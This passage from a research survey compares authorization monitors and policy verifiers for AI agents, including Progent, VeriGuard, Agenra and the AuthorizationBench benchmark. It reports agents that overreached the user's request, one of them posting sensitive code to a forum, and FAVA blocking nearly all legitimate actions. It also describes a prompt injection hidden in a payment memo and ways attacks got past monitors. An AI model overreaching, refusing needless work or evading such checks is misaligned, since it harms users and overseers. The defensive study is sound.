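1. A language model reads the task and fills in a structured permission. Its main fields are the intent, the assets involved, the actions, the obligations, and the sinks, which are the places that data or effects can reach. Each entry carries an evidence span that links it to the passage or event it came from.
2. Ordinary code turns the permission into a graph. The nodes include data sources, tool calls and sinks, and the edges show data flows, required order, and which event led to another.
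3. Before any call with an effect, an SMT solver checks the graph against the policy. It uses connections that the system observed or the policy defines, but not connections that the model only inferred.
4. When something new happens, FAVA adds it to the graph and checks again before the next call with an effect.

The instruction about tests becomes

A[v, commit] ⇒ Seen(tests_passed, v),

where A[v, commit] means that step v may commit code. The step needs an earlier observation that the tests passed. A ban on sending out secrets becomes

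∀v: ¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, send]),

where H[v, secret] means that secret data has reached step v. The label spreads along the data-flow edges, and only a trusted operation such as redaction can remove it. A model's summary of a file therefore still counts as secret. In the case of the agent that prepares a Slack message from logs containing a key, this rule would block the message even if the key appeared in an unfamiliar form.

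The evidence spans make mistakes easier to find. If FAVA blocks a message, a reviewer can trace the decision to the words behind each label, which is harder with a model that only outputs "unsafe". However, the spans do not show whether the model interpreted those words correctly.

ActGov's solver runs before deployment and considers every possible combination of records, while FAVA's runs during the task and considers one graph. FAVA's graphs are small, so the median check took less than a millisecond. Reading the instructions and building the first graph took an average of 18.9 seconds.

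### What FAVA's score measures

FAVA's developers tested it on 801 cases and report that it made the right decision in 90.5 per cent of them. Its accuracy differed greatly between the four sets of cases. The last column of the table gives the score a system would get by blocking everything.

| Cases | Legitimate actions allowed | Forbidden actions blocked | FAVA's score | Score for blocking everything |
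|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 1 of 16 | 196 of 201 | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| OpenAgentSafety | 2 of 56 | 301 of 303 | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| ActPlane, public cases | 15 of 15 | 20 of 20 | 100% | 57.1% |
| ActPlane, traces | 76 of 76 | 114 of 114 | 100% | 60.0% |
| All | 94 of 163 | 631 of 638 | 90.5% | 79.7% |

On the two larger sets, FAVA allowed three of 72 legitimate actions and did no better than a system that refuses everything. An agent this restricted would be of little use. The restriction is partly deliberate, because FAVA blocks any action if the model has described the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous, even when the solver finds no violation.

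The perfect scores are less impressive than they look. In the trace cases, the benchmark supplied evidence of each violation and FAVA attached it to the relevant step, so FAVA did not have to discover the violation. FAVA's developers reimplemented two competing methods, and both also scored 100 per cent on these cases. On the 35 public cases, a model whose only safeguard was safety instructions in its prompt also made no errors.

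Most of the errors arose when the model turned text into a permission. In one case, the agent wrote an apology that quoted the offensive remark it was apologising for, and FAVA blocked it as newly written abuse. In another, the model missed a project's rules about tests, so the solver had nothing to enforce and allowed the action. Zhang and colleagues conclude that further work on FAVA should focus on reading text more accurately rather than on the solver. ActGov has the same weakness, because its rules depend on a model to identify where an argument came from.

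### What six systems represent

The table compares ActGov and FAVA with PAuth, Sapien, CaMeL and Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization. Each cell describes what the system's check can use.

| | ActGov | FAVA | PAuth | Sapien | CaMeL | Commit-time authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | one trusted user | no field | user and services, by signature | one trusted user | who may receive each value | whoever issued the approval |
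| Request | the tools and resources it needs | intent and obligations | the signed text | permitted sequences of calls | a fixed program | only the approved effect |
| Arguments | role and origin, not value | resources requested | exact values | values or conditions | computed by the program | exact values |
| Provenance | six classes | data-flow edges | signed computations | links to earlier results | tags on every value | of the approval, not the data |
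| History | selected facts | all recorded events | results the call depends on | position in the sequence | position in the program | completed prerequisites |
| Effect | broad tags | kinds of sink | no | no | no | the exact change |
| Expiry | no field | no field | meant to end with the task | when the sequence is complete | when the program ends | live approvals and single-use reservations |

All six systems represent arguments and history in some form, but none represents the principal well. ActGov and Sapien assume that one user gave the task. Even commit-time authorization, which records who issued an approval, does not track authority through a chain of sub-agents. None of them could determine by itself whether a booking agent's right to pay came from the user, as the Tokyo flight example requires.

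Effects and expiry receive almost as little coverage. Commit-time authorization represents both precisely, but it starts from an approval and does not examine the request that led to it. The other systems mostly let permission expire when the task ends, which does not help with an assistant that runs for months. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) tests agents that keep their earlier approvals. These agents carry out a new action without asking whenever their stored approvals cover everything the action needs, even if the user gave those approvals for other tasks.

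*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, in which each confirmation lets one unchanged action run once. It also separates information from consent, so if the agent asks why the user wants to cancel an order, the answer does not authorize the cancellation. In the refund example, a user who tells the agent which of two payers they meant would still have to approve the payment. In one mode of *AID-Guard* (2026), the service makes the change, uses up the permission and updates a quota in a single transaction. The quota would provide the running total needed to stop the ten payments of $499.

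### Several layers instead of one model

There are good reasons to keep some of the missing fields out of ActGov's records, because different organisations hold the facts. An approval service records whether the user has withdrawn consent, a bank records whether a refund has gone out, and the software that runs the agents tracks whether a sub-agent may still act. A shared model would need fresh copies of all these facts, and a copy can be out of date when the agent acts.

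Commit-time authorization shows that services can keep their own facts and still contribute to one decision. Each service signs its own claim and attaches the identifier of the justification it supports. The final check accepts only claims with the same identifier, so it cannot combine parts of different approvals. The services need to share only the identifier, which is much easier to agree on than a common description of every task, tool and document.

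The layers also serve different purposes. Sharma and colleagues distinguish access control, which sets standing limits, from authorization, which concerns what one user has asked for. If an administrator caps payments at $500 and the user asks the agent to pay $100, the cap does not entitle the agent to pay $499. Tiffany and colleagues leave the question of whether a risky action needs a second confirmation to a later layer, because the answer depends on how easily someone could undo the action and how much risk the user accepts, and the request contains neither.

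A separate layer is also useful when another one fails. If ActGov's model records the wrong provenance for an account number, every rule that relies on that record will also be wrong. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests credentials that name the task, the permitted action and resource, and an expiry time. The service checks them before it acts, and the agent's model can neither write nor extend them. If the bank accepted only a credential for paying Dana, it would not pay the stranger even if the record were wrong. However, the researchers wrote the permissions for each task themselves in these tests. For the refund, someone would first have to establish that Dana was the payer.

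Each layer can refuse legitimate work, and a user may have trouble finding out which one did. Layers also miss dangerous combinations if none of them receives all the relevant facts. A credential that permits transfers and a label that marks the memo as untrusted protect the refund only if the same check receives both. This is a strong argument for a shared representation of the call, its arguments and their provenance, which the monitor next to the agent can observe directly. The case for including consent, expiry and account balances is much weaker, because other services hold those facts and can change them after the monitor has checked them.

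## Can a written policy capture what the user meant?

A monitor that enforces a written policy also enforces any mistakes in it. A policy can differ from what the user meant in four ways.

| Failure | In the refund example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | two people sent money last week | the words fit either payment |
| Unstated limit | the refund would overdraw the account | nobody mentioned overdrafts, so the policy allows it |
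| Wrong translation | the generator leaves out the check on the amount | the policy allows a payment of $1,200 |
| Later change | the user adds "just send half" | the policy still requires $120 and blocks $60 |

Suppose Dana sent $120 on Tuesday and Omar sent $45 on Thursday. "Refund the person who sent me money last week" could now mean either of them. The Sapien-style policy for this request finds two payments and refuses any refund, which is safe but unhelpful. If the generator had left out the check that only one payment matches, the policy would select whichever payment came first in the history, so who got the money would depend on the bank's sort order.

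An unstated limit is harder to notice because no word in the request is unclear. Qu and colleagues found that coding agents overreached more often when the prompt did not state what the user consented to.

### When a request and a policy agree

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a standard for a correct policy, which it calls mutual entailment. The request and the policy should give the same answer about every action in every state that the system can reach. In symbols,

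∀s ∈ R, ∀a: Request(s, a) = Policy(s, a),

where R is the set of reachable states, a is a proposed action, and both functions return "allow" or "deny". If the policy allows something that the request does not cover, the agent can overreach. If it denies something that the request does cover, the agent cannot finish its work.

This standard is demanding because it covers "every state", so a few successful runs are weak evidence that a policy is right. In a week when only Dana has paid and the account is full, a careless policy and a careful one may behave identically. They differ when two people have paid, when nobody has, when the balance is low, or when the user has already refunded Dana from a phone.

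Nobody can directly check whether a policy meets this standard. Software can compute what the policy allows, but an English sentence does not specify what is authorized in every state. With two payers, for example, the sentence leaves unclear whether a payment to Dana is authorized. A language model could supply an answer, but that would be another interpretation and might repeat the generator's mistake. The set of states is also open-ended, because agents combine tools as they go and can visit any web address.

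The position paper divides the problem into three parts, all unsolved. One is grounding, which means determining what the terms in a request refer to. For example, "sent me money" could include a salary, a shop's refund or a transfer from the user's own savings account. Another is synthesis, which means producing a policy with a known limit on how far it can diverge from the request, and updating it as the task develops.

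Restricting the policy or the request might make a comparison reliable enough to be useful. A restricted policy language for refunds might permit one payment and only simple conditions on the recipient, amount and date. Software could then list the situations in which two candidate policies differ, and a person could review the list. A schema for requests would work like a form, with fields for the payer, the dates, the amount, and what to do if several payments match. An empty last field would reveal the problem with Dana and Omar before the agent started. But a person or program would still have to fill in the form from the user's sentence, and the form would have no field for a limit its designer never considered.

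### Catching a wrong translation

Translation failure is the easiest of the four to measure, because researchers can choose clear requests and write the correct answers themselves. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested how well language models turn help-desk requests for access changes into structured records. In a small network with 252 entities, accuracy ranged from 24.2 to 96.9 per cent, depending on the model. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) concludes that interpreting the request is harder than writing the policy code, which fits the errors that FAVA's developers found.

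Back-translation is one way to look for such errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies it to rules in Datalog, a logic language. Its pipeline splits a written policy into numbered requirements and generates rules from them. A model then describes each rule in plain English without seeing the requirement behind it, and the pipeline compares the description with that requirement. The aim is faithfulness, meaning that each rule has a requirement that justifies it. The pipeline must also achieve coverage, meaning that the rules represent every relevant requirement.

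For the refund, a back-translation might read "allow one payment of any amount to the first person who sent money last week". A user who saw this would notice both the missing check on the amount and the arbitrary choice between Dana and Omar. The method is also fast. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports checking 1,148 rules this way in about three minutes. However, back-translation cannot reveal the missing overdraft limit, because neither the request nor the policy mentions one, so the two texts match.

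### Whether ambiguity is a separate problem

Sharma and colleagues, who designed PAuth, argue that ambiguity and authorization are separate problems. Even when a request is as clear as "transfer exactly $100 to Bob", an OAuth token permits more than the user asked for, so removing ambiguity would not fix the token. To resolve ambiguity, they suggest that the agent restate its interpretation and wait for the user to confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. The rest of their paper assumes that requests are unambiguous.

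Surapani and colleagues consider the gap more serious. They argue that if the user's intent is captured only by a model with no formal semantics (rules that give each request an exact meaning), everything after that point "rests on an uncertain foundation". They also object that having a model write the policy that governs it is circular. Isolating the policy generator, as Tiffany and colleagues do, reduces the risk from this circularity but does not make the interpretation of the user's intent correct.

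When only Dana has paid, the request is clear enough, and Sharma and colleagues have the better argument.

When there are two payers, asking the user to confirm helps only after the agent has read the payment history. Before that, the agent can only repeat the request, and a user who has forgotten about Omar would agree. By the time the agent can offer a choice between Dana's $120 and Omar's $45, it has also read the planted memo. Trusted software should therefore write the question from the bank's own fields, much like ASU's approval cards.

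Asking the user to confirm a restated request does not help with the overdraft unless the system adds the resulting balance, because the restatement leaves out whatever the request left out. A formal semantics has the same limitation. It could establish that "the person" requires exactly one payer, and so make the system ask whenever there are two, but it could not determine which payer the user meant or that the user would rather wait a week than pay an overdraft fee.

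Ambiguity is therefore a separate research problem, but a deployed system cannot avoid it. PAuth is meant to allow exactly the calls that a task implies, but when the user's words could mean either of two payments, it is unclear which calls those are. The phrase "uncertain foundation" is fair for requests that depend on unstated assumptions, but it seems too strong for a request that names a recipient and an amount.

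Asking the user also works only if the agent recognises that it should ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) uses the request "clean up my Gmail", which could mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing. An agent passes only if it raises the ambiguity or offers the options. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave agents vague instructions for running software systems. Most acted less often when the target was less clear. A missing target is easy to ask about because the agent can see the candidates, as with Dana and Omar. But the agents acted almost as often when a mistake could do widespread damage as when it could not. This suggests that agents may not stop to ask about unstated limits, which matter most when the possible damage is large.

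### Refinement, templates and formal semantics

Surapani and colleagues propose three ways to close the gap between a request and a policy, and note that none yet comes with guarantees.

In interactive scope refinement, the system shows the user a readable statement of the permission, such as "one payment of $120 to Dana", which the user can approve, narrow or reject. This resolves the choice between Dana and Omar and catches many translation errors, because the user sees a concrete result without reading policy code. But this takes the user's attention. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels and how much they trust the agent, but also on time and fatigue. The practitioners cared about whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it, as well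 as whether the system allowed it.

Task templates are permissions that someone approves in advance for a common kind of task. A bank's refund template might allow one payment to the sender of a chosen incoming payment, for no more than the amount received, and only if the balance stays above zero. An expert can set limits like the overdraft rule once for every customer, so users don't have to mention them. But templates are rigid, and this one would stop a user from returning Dana's $120 with $10 extra as thanks. A model also still has to pick the right template for each request.

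Formal semantics would provide a provably sound mapping from language to policies. Surapani and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on such a mapping when they ask which of their own requirements software could verify. Software can check that a record of delegation exists and that a credential expires, but without a way to translate language into logic, it cannot check that the record reflects what the user intended or that the expiry time suits the task. A formal semantics for a small vocabulary of banking requests seems feasible, but it would be hard to distinguish from a set of templates. Nobody has shown how it would work for open-ended requests.

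Combining templates for common, risky actions with refinement for the details seems most practical. This approach would still miss unstated limits in unusual tasks, where no expert has written a template and the user doesn't know what to look for.

### AuthorizationBench and its contracts

To measure whether agents stay within a request, researchers first have to decide what the request authorizes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, did this for AuthorizationBench, the benchmark in which agents overreached in 19.2 per cent of runs. They collected 44 real cases of overreach from online forums, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research papers. They turned each into an authorization contract,

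A = (I, C, O),

where I is the user's instruction, C lists results that would count as completing the task, and O lists actions outside the authorization. In one contract, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. Posting on the forum from the user's account belongs to O. In a test run, an agent posted sensitive code there and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task and overreached.

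The benchmark varies three dimensions of each case:

- The trigger is the pressure that might lead an agent to overreach. There are 14 kinds, including a vague scope, a phrase with two readings, an old instruction that no longer applies, and a change in unwritten social norms. Two of the 14 are prompt injections.
- The consequence is whether the overreach directly causes harm, such as a financial loss or a breach of privacy.
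- The domain is one of ten settings, such as travel, finance or healthcare.

The researchers expanded the 44 cases to 286 tasks by changing one dimension at a time. Every task can be completed without overreach, but the sandbox also allows the unauthorized route. A simulated user answers questions but never volunteers a warning. Four models ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs.

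| Model | Runs with overreach | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 94.8% |

Agents overreached in 19.3 per cent of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort, so more reasoning made almost no difference overall. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under prompt injection (17.6 per cent). More than a third of the overreach occurred in tasks where it caused no direct harm, so checking only for damage would have missed those cases.

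Agents that asked the user something before finishing overreached in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. This difference may exaggerate how much asking would help, because the simulated user had a list of the forbidden actions and refused them, whereas the real people in Yan's study approved about two-thirds of the overreaching actions that their own rules referred to them for approval. In 68 per cent of the runs where an agent both overreached and asked a question, the agent asked its first question only after its first unauthorized action.

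### Who decided what the user had authorized

AuthorizationBench first takes the boundary for each case from its source, such as a forum post complaining about an agent. GLM 5.3 then drafted the contract, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked it against the source. Both models also took the test, but GLM 5.3 had the worst score, so drafting the contracts gave it no obvious advantage. Two people reviewed 35 of the 286 tasks and judged nearly all of them well designed. Claude Opus 5.5 decided whether each run contained a forbidden action, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 runs.

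One of the three disagreements shows how hard it is to write down the boundary. The user asked the agent to send the performance dates from a set of show records to a booking agent. The contract forbade sending the full export, which included guest lists and venue access codes. The agent sent the dates along with the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human reviewer considered the extra details unauthorized because the user had asked only for dates. The model classified them as ordinary context because they did not match the forbidden export. The disagreement was only about what the word "dates" covered, not about what the agent had sent.

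A contract also lists only the actions that someone thought to forbid. If an agent overreaches in some other way, the benchmark counts it as staying within its authorization, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The contracts share this weakness with generated policies, even though the people who wrote them already knew how an agent had gone wrong.

### Repairing a permission when instructions change

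A policy that matched the user's original request becomes wrong when the user changes that request. The system could discard the old permission, but the user would have to approve many things again. Keeping the old permission could let the agent act on outdated instructions.

*Authorization Closure Graph* takes a middle approach. Each node in its graph holds something the user authorized, a fact from a trusted source, or a value computed from these. Arrows show which nodes depend on which, and every node has a version number. Suppose a user is booking flights for two passengers, A and B, with a limit of $100 each, and then moves B's trip to Saturday.

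1. The system replaces B's travel date in the graph.
2. It invalidates everything that depends on that date, such as B's chosen flight, and leaves A's booking alone.
3. It looks up B's new fare, which is $120.
4. It asks the user only for what is missing, a higher price limit for B.
5. It checks the booking again just before it goes through, and holds it back if any fact or approval has changed.

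If Δ is the set of nodes that a revision changes directly, the system updates only

I = Δ ∪ descendants(Δ).

The system also avoids redundant questions by asking for only one missing fact when that fact would supply two others. A new consequence always needs its own approval. For example, a user who pays a $348 fare with a nonrefundable $500 certificate loses $152, and must approve that loss separately from the purchase. The user cannot override a business rule, so the system blocks any action that breaks one. In the refund example, "just send half" would change the amount to $60 and keep Dana as the recipient.

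The researchers tested the graph with three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks with simulated users. The table shows how many tasks the agent completed without making any unauthorized or rule-breaking change.

| Model | Airline, no guard | Airline, graph | Retail, no guard | Retail, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.0% | 80.0% | 86.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 50.0% | 64.0% | 59.6% | 69.3% |
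| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 50.0% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 82.5% |

Across 492 runs, the number with an unsafe change fell from 75 to 8. With three competing guards, between 41 and 45 runs still had one. A separate test deliberately changed permissions and facts, and let the system ask the user for up to four missing items. The system completed 91.7 per cent of the cases safely with the graph, but 37.5 per cent if it cancelled every approval after each change. Reusing old approvals without checking them led to hundreds of unsafe actions.

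These are good results for a mechanism that updates permissions, but they depend on correct inputs. Developers write the rules that say which values depend on which. If they forget that B's seat depends on B's flight, an approval for the old seat stays valid after the flight changes. The system also has to turn the user's new message into the right update. "Just send half" is easy to interpret, but "actually, make it the other one" could refer to a payer, an account or an amount. The graph limits how far a misreading spreads, but it doesn't prevent the misreading.

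### A follow-up after reading untrusted text

Changing instructions are more dangerous when the agent has already read a stranger's text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent working on GitLab, a site where software teams discuss bugs and other issues. The user first writes "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". A suitable policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then writes "summarize issue 745 for me".

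The safest option is to clear the agent's memory and generate a new policy from the new request, but the agent then loses useful information. If it keeps its memory, the system has to adjust the policy while the agent's context still contains text from the issue, which an attacker may have written. The permission to comment should also lapse, because the agent doesn't need it to write a summary. Otherwise, an instruction planted in the issue could lead the agent to use the leftover permission to post under the user's name.

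An isolated policy generator could handle this follow-up, because the user's message names the issue, but not "now summarize the one it depends on", because the other issue's number appears only in the untrusted page. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent might reasonably notice the dependency itself and summarize both issues. They distinguish this from a prompt injection by where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. For policies that change during a conversation, they recommend languages that support automated reasoning, so that a system can work out how each new rule changes the agent's overall privileges. This would show that the agent was about to gain access to a second issue, but the user would still have to say whether the follow-up covered it.

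### A test with independent judges

None of these studies tests the agreement standard with people who had no part in writing the policies. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* compares its rules with a model's reading of the original text and acknowledges that this does not measure correctness against an independent human specification. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, the researchers, helped by a language model, rated the faithfulness of their own system's output. The human reviewers in AuthorizationBench judged tasks and agents' behaviour, not generated policies.

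A better test would start with requests from real users and have a policy generator write a policy for each. The researchers would then build concrete situations around each request, including ones the user didn't mention. For the refund, these would include two payers, a low balance and an earlier refund. Several independent people would see the request, the situation and a proposed call, and decide whether the request authorized the call. Comparing their decisions with the policy's would give separate rates for calls it wrongly allows and calls it wrongly blocks. This would only sample the reachable states, but it would use independent judgments of what a request authorizes, which benchmark designers now decide themselves.

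The person who made each request should also answer, because what they wanted may differ from what others take their words to mean. Yan similarly recorded whether a task required an action separately from whether the participant wanted the assistant to take it. If the judges disagree over whether to refund Dana or Omar, no fixed choice of payer can match all their answers, and the policy should make the agent ask.

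## What an automatic check proves

Even if independent judges agreed with a policy in every situation they considered, software would still have to enforce it. Developers often call such software "verified", which can refer to four different checks.

| Object of the check | Question in the refund example | When the check runs |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | Do the rules together allow a payment that a stated safety rule forbids? | before deployment, or when the policy changes |
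| The policy code | Does the code refuse every payment that its specification forbids? | before the task |
| The enforcing program | Does the monitor apply whatever policy it receives correctly? | while developers build the monitor |
| One call | Does this payment of $120 to Dana satisfy the policy? | just before the payment |

A check on the policy, its code or the monitor can cover every possible input, as ActGov's solver query does. A check on a single call covers only that call, and its result is reliable only if the policy and the monitor are correct. None of these four checks tests whether the policy matches what the user wanted.

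### Progent: does an update widen the permission?

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose policies are sets of rules for tool calls. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet conditions, such as equalling a fixed value, staying within a limit or matching a text pattern. Forbidding rules take priority, and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and can propose changes as the agent learns more.

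The model reads untrusted text when it proposes a change, so Progent compares the new policy with the old one before applying it. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A change from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. Narrowings take effect automatically, but expansions need approval.

Suppose the policy permits a payment of at most $120 to Dana, and the model proposes raising the limit to $200. The solver looks for a payment that the new policy allows and the old one does not:

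recipient = Dana ∧ amount ≤ 200 ∧ ¬(recipient = Dana ∧ amount ≤ 120).

A payment of $150 to Dana satisfies this formula, so the change is an expansion. If the model had proposed lowering the limit from $200 to $120, the solver would have to find an amount at most $120 and more than $200. No such amount exists, so that change is a narrowing.

| Proposed replacement for "at most $120 to Dana" | Payment that only the new policy allows | Result |
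|---|---|---|
| at most $200 to Dana | $150 to Dana | expansion, needs approval |
| at most $60 to Dana | none | narrowing, applies automatically |
| at most $50 to Omar | $50 to Omar | expansion, needs approval |

The last row needs approval even though its limit is lower, because the old policy did not allow any payment to Omar.

Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of permitted calls can only stay the same or shrink between approvals. The guarantee starts from the first policy, which the solver does not compare with anything. If that policy lets send_money pay anyone, the agent can pay the stranger without an update. The comparison also treats each call separately, so two payments of $120 to Dana both comply.

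*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) argues that Progent's updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions, and that the model may relax the rules if it fails to filter them out. In the May 2026 version of Progent, the solver would flag such a change as an expansion. Someone still has to refuse it, and the solver cannot distinguish a necessary expansion from a malicious one.

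Progent's best-known results do not test this guarantee, because the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. In that setup, with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. The first policy alone, without updates, reduced it to 2.5 per cent. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but this result assumes that the person would reject an attacker's address. Only 6 per cent of updates were expansions, so asking the user about each expansion seems practical.

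### VeriGuard: does the code meet its specification?

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, use a program verifier to check policy code that a language model has written. The specification consists of preconditions, which must hold before the code runs, and postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. The standard notation for this is

{precondition} program {postcondition}.

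A simplified policy function for the refund might contain a mistake:

```
def policy(recipient, amount, payer, paid):
    return recipient == payer or amount == paid
```

Suppose the precondition is that `paid` is greater than zero, and the postcondition is that whenever the function returns true, the recipient is the payer and the amount equals what they paid. The verifier would reject this function because it allows a payment of $120 to the stranger. Replacing `or` with `and` fixes the mistake, and the proof then covers every recipient and amount, including untested ones.

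VeriGuard produces a verified policy in four steps.

1. A language model writes the policy code and its conditions from a request in ordinary English.
2. The system looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
3. It generates ordinary software tests and corrects the code until the tests pass or it reaches a limit on attempts.
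4. Nagini, a verifier for Python, attempts the proof. If the proof fails, the model revises the code or the conditions and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

If the model can revise the conditions, a proof may succeed only because the model has weakened them. The model could also leave the amount out of both the code and the postcondition. Nagini would then prove that the code meets its specification, and the agent could pay Dana $1,200. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is meaningful only if the user checks that the conditions express their intent.

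Another gap appears when the policy runs. The function needs values for `payer` and `paid`, and VeriGuard has a language model extract such values from the agent's inputs and outputs. If the model supplies the stranger's account number from the memo as `payer`, a payment of the right amount to the stranger satisfies the policy. Zhang and colleagues criticise VeriGuard for verifying policy logic separately from the situations an agent encounters. ActGov only partly avoids this problem, because a model also fills in some of its records.

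With Gemini 2.5 Pro, VeriGuard blocked 99 per cent of the forbidden actions in Mind2Web-SC, a benchmark of rules about which users may do what on the web. About 5 per cent of the actions it blocked were legitimate. The published scores do not separate mistakes in the policies from mistakes in extracting the values.

### Agenra: is the enforcing program correct?

In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) prove properties of the monitor itself. They wrote its core in Lean, a programming language that can also express and check mathematical proofs. The compiled core makes each decision, and ordinary Python code passes calls to it and runs the tools.

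In their main example, an agent must send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. The policy language can express each part of this task:

- Labels mark the report as confidential and the output of a tool called Sanitize as public. Only public data may go into an email.
- A slot holds Alice's address, and only a designated directory lookup can fill it.
- An origin rule requires the body of the email to come from Sanitize. Other text does not qualify, even if it is identical.
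- A quota allows one attempt to send. The user's permissions and a separate ceiling set by the application must both have room for it.

The core deducts an attempt from the quota before the tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. Therefore, in the refund example, a lost reply could not lead to a second payment. But if the first payment had failed, Dana would get nothing until someone granted another attempt.

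Several theorems describe the monitor's guarantees. When it accepts a call subject to an origin rule, its records show that the argument came from the required operation. Both the user and the application permit every accepted effect, and no count exceeds its quota. Under further assumptions about labels and data tracking, confidential data can leave only through a declared release such as Sanitize. The Lean proof of this result covers a restricted version that applies to the running monitor.

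The most original theorem is about changes to a policy. Suppose one permission lets an agent delete object B once, another lets it delete object A once, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. A developer then widens the permission for B to cover A as well.

| Calls, in order | Old policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| delete B, then A | allows both | allows both |
| delete A, then B | allows both | allows A, then blocks B |
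| delete A twice | blocks the second | allows both |

Under the widened policy, deleting A uses up the permission that B needs, so the change breaks a legitimate task as well as permitting a forbidden one. A comparison of individual calls, like Progent's, would miss the broken task because each call is still allowed on its own.

Agenra certifies a policy change by relating the usage counts under the old and new policies. Whenever the old policy permits a call, the new one must permit it too, and the resulting counts must still be related. If this holds at the start and after every possible call, then by induction the new policy permits every sequence of calls that the old one did, regardless of length.

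The researchers tested this on 51 changes they wrote themselves. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved existing tasks and none of the 30 that broke one. It also certified a real change in which Dyad, an app builder, raised a free-message limit from five to ten. Because the test changes were mostly invented, the perfect score does not show how many real changes Agenra could certify.

A policy that preserves old tasks can still be unsafe. For example, a policy that raises the report's quota to two sends passes the test but allows a second email. Agenra therefore has a separate search that uses the core's functions to look for forbidden sequences up to a chosen length. For the report task, searching all sequences of up to six events took less than a second, but sequences of up to eight took about two and a half minutes and more than 12 million steps. The search also looks for a sequence that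 completes the task, since a policy that blocks everything would otherwise pass.

### Cedar: a proved model and a tested program

Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services, uses Lean differently. Its rules permit or forbid a principal to take an action on a resource, and can include conditions. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe a Lean model of the language and proofs about it, including a proof that a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one.

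Applications use a separate implementation written in Rust. The developers generate many test inputs and check that the Rust program and the Lean model give the same answers. This is good evidence that the program is correct, but not a proof. Agenra avoids this gap by running the Lean code itself. In its tests, short workflows took up to twice as long as with a Python version of the monitor, but still only about one to three milliseconds.

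Cedar can also translate policies into logical formulas. A solver can then check whether a rewritten set of policies permits exactly the same requests as the original, which is useful when a company reorganises its rules. Cedar decides each request from the facts the application supplies, so an earlier refund could not affect the decision unless the bank included it.

### What the proofs assume

The table compares the guarantees with what each system has to take for granted.

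| | Progent | VeriGuard | Agenra | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | an unapproved update permits no new call | the policy code meets its conditions | accepted calls obey the rules on origin, permission and quota; certified changes preserve old tasks | the language model has its stated properties; two policies permit the same requests |
| Domain | all arguments that the rules can describe, one call at a time | all inputs that meet the preconditions | the monitor's recorded states, with calls handled one at a time | all requests that fit a declared data format |
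| Labels and input facts | no labels; the first policy and any approval are correct | a model extracts the right values | sources have correct labels, and the monitor knows every input to a value | the application supplies correct facts |
| Tool declarations | tool names and arguments show what a call does | the description of the agent is accurate | tools have only their declared effects | the named action matches what the application will do |
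| Complete mediation | every call passes through the monitor | every action reaches a checkpoint | no call bypasses the core, and Python runs exactly the call it checked | the application always asks Cedar and obeys the answer |

These assumptions can fail in practice. When Progent runs between an existing agent and its outside tools, it cannot see calls to the agent's built-in tools. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, most of the attacks that got past Progent used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. In one of Agenra's tests, a tool declared fewer effects than it had, and the monitor allowed a deletion that the policy did not permit.

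A correct decision must also be enforced. When VeriGuard only warned the agent that an action broke the policy and prompted it for a new plan, 11.9 per cent of attacks still succeeded, because the agent could go ahead anyway. Also blocking the offending tool call reduced this to almost zero.

### A valid proof and a wrong payment

An automatic check proves that the monitor's decision follows the policy if the facts given to the monitor are true. If a fact is false, the proof is still valid, but the decision may be wrong. For example, suppose a policy forbids payments to any account number that came from untrusted text, and a model mislabels a number from a planted memo as part of the bank's record. The monitor applies the policy correctly to that label and allows a payment the policy was meant to block.

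Small error rates add up over a long task. As an illustration, suppose a model mislabels the origin of the data in 1 per cent of calls, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in 40 calls is

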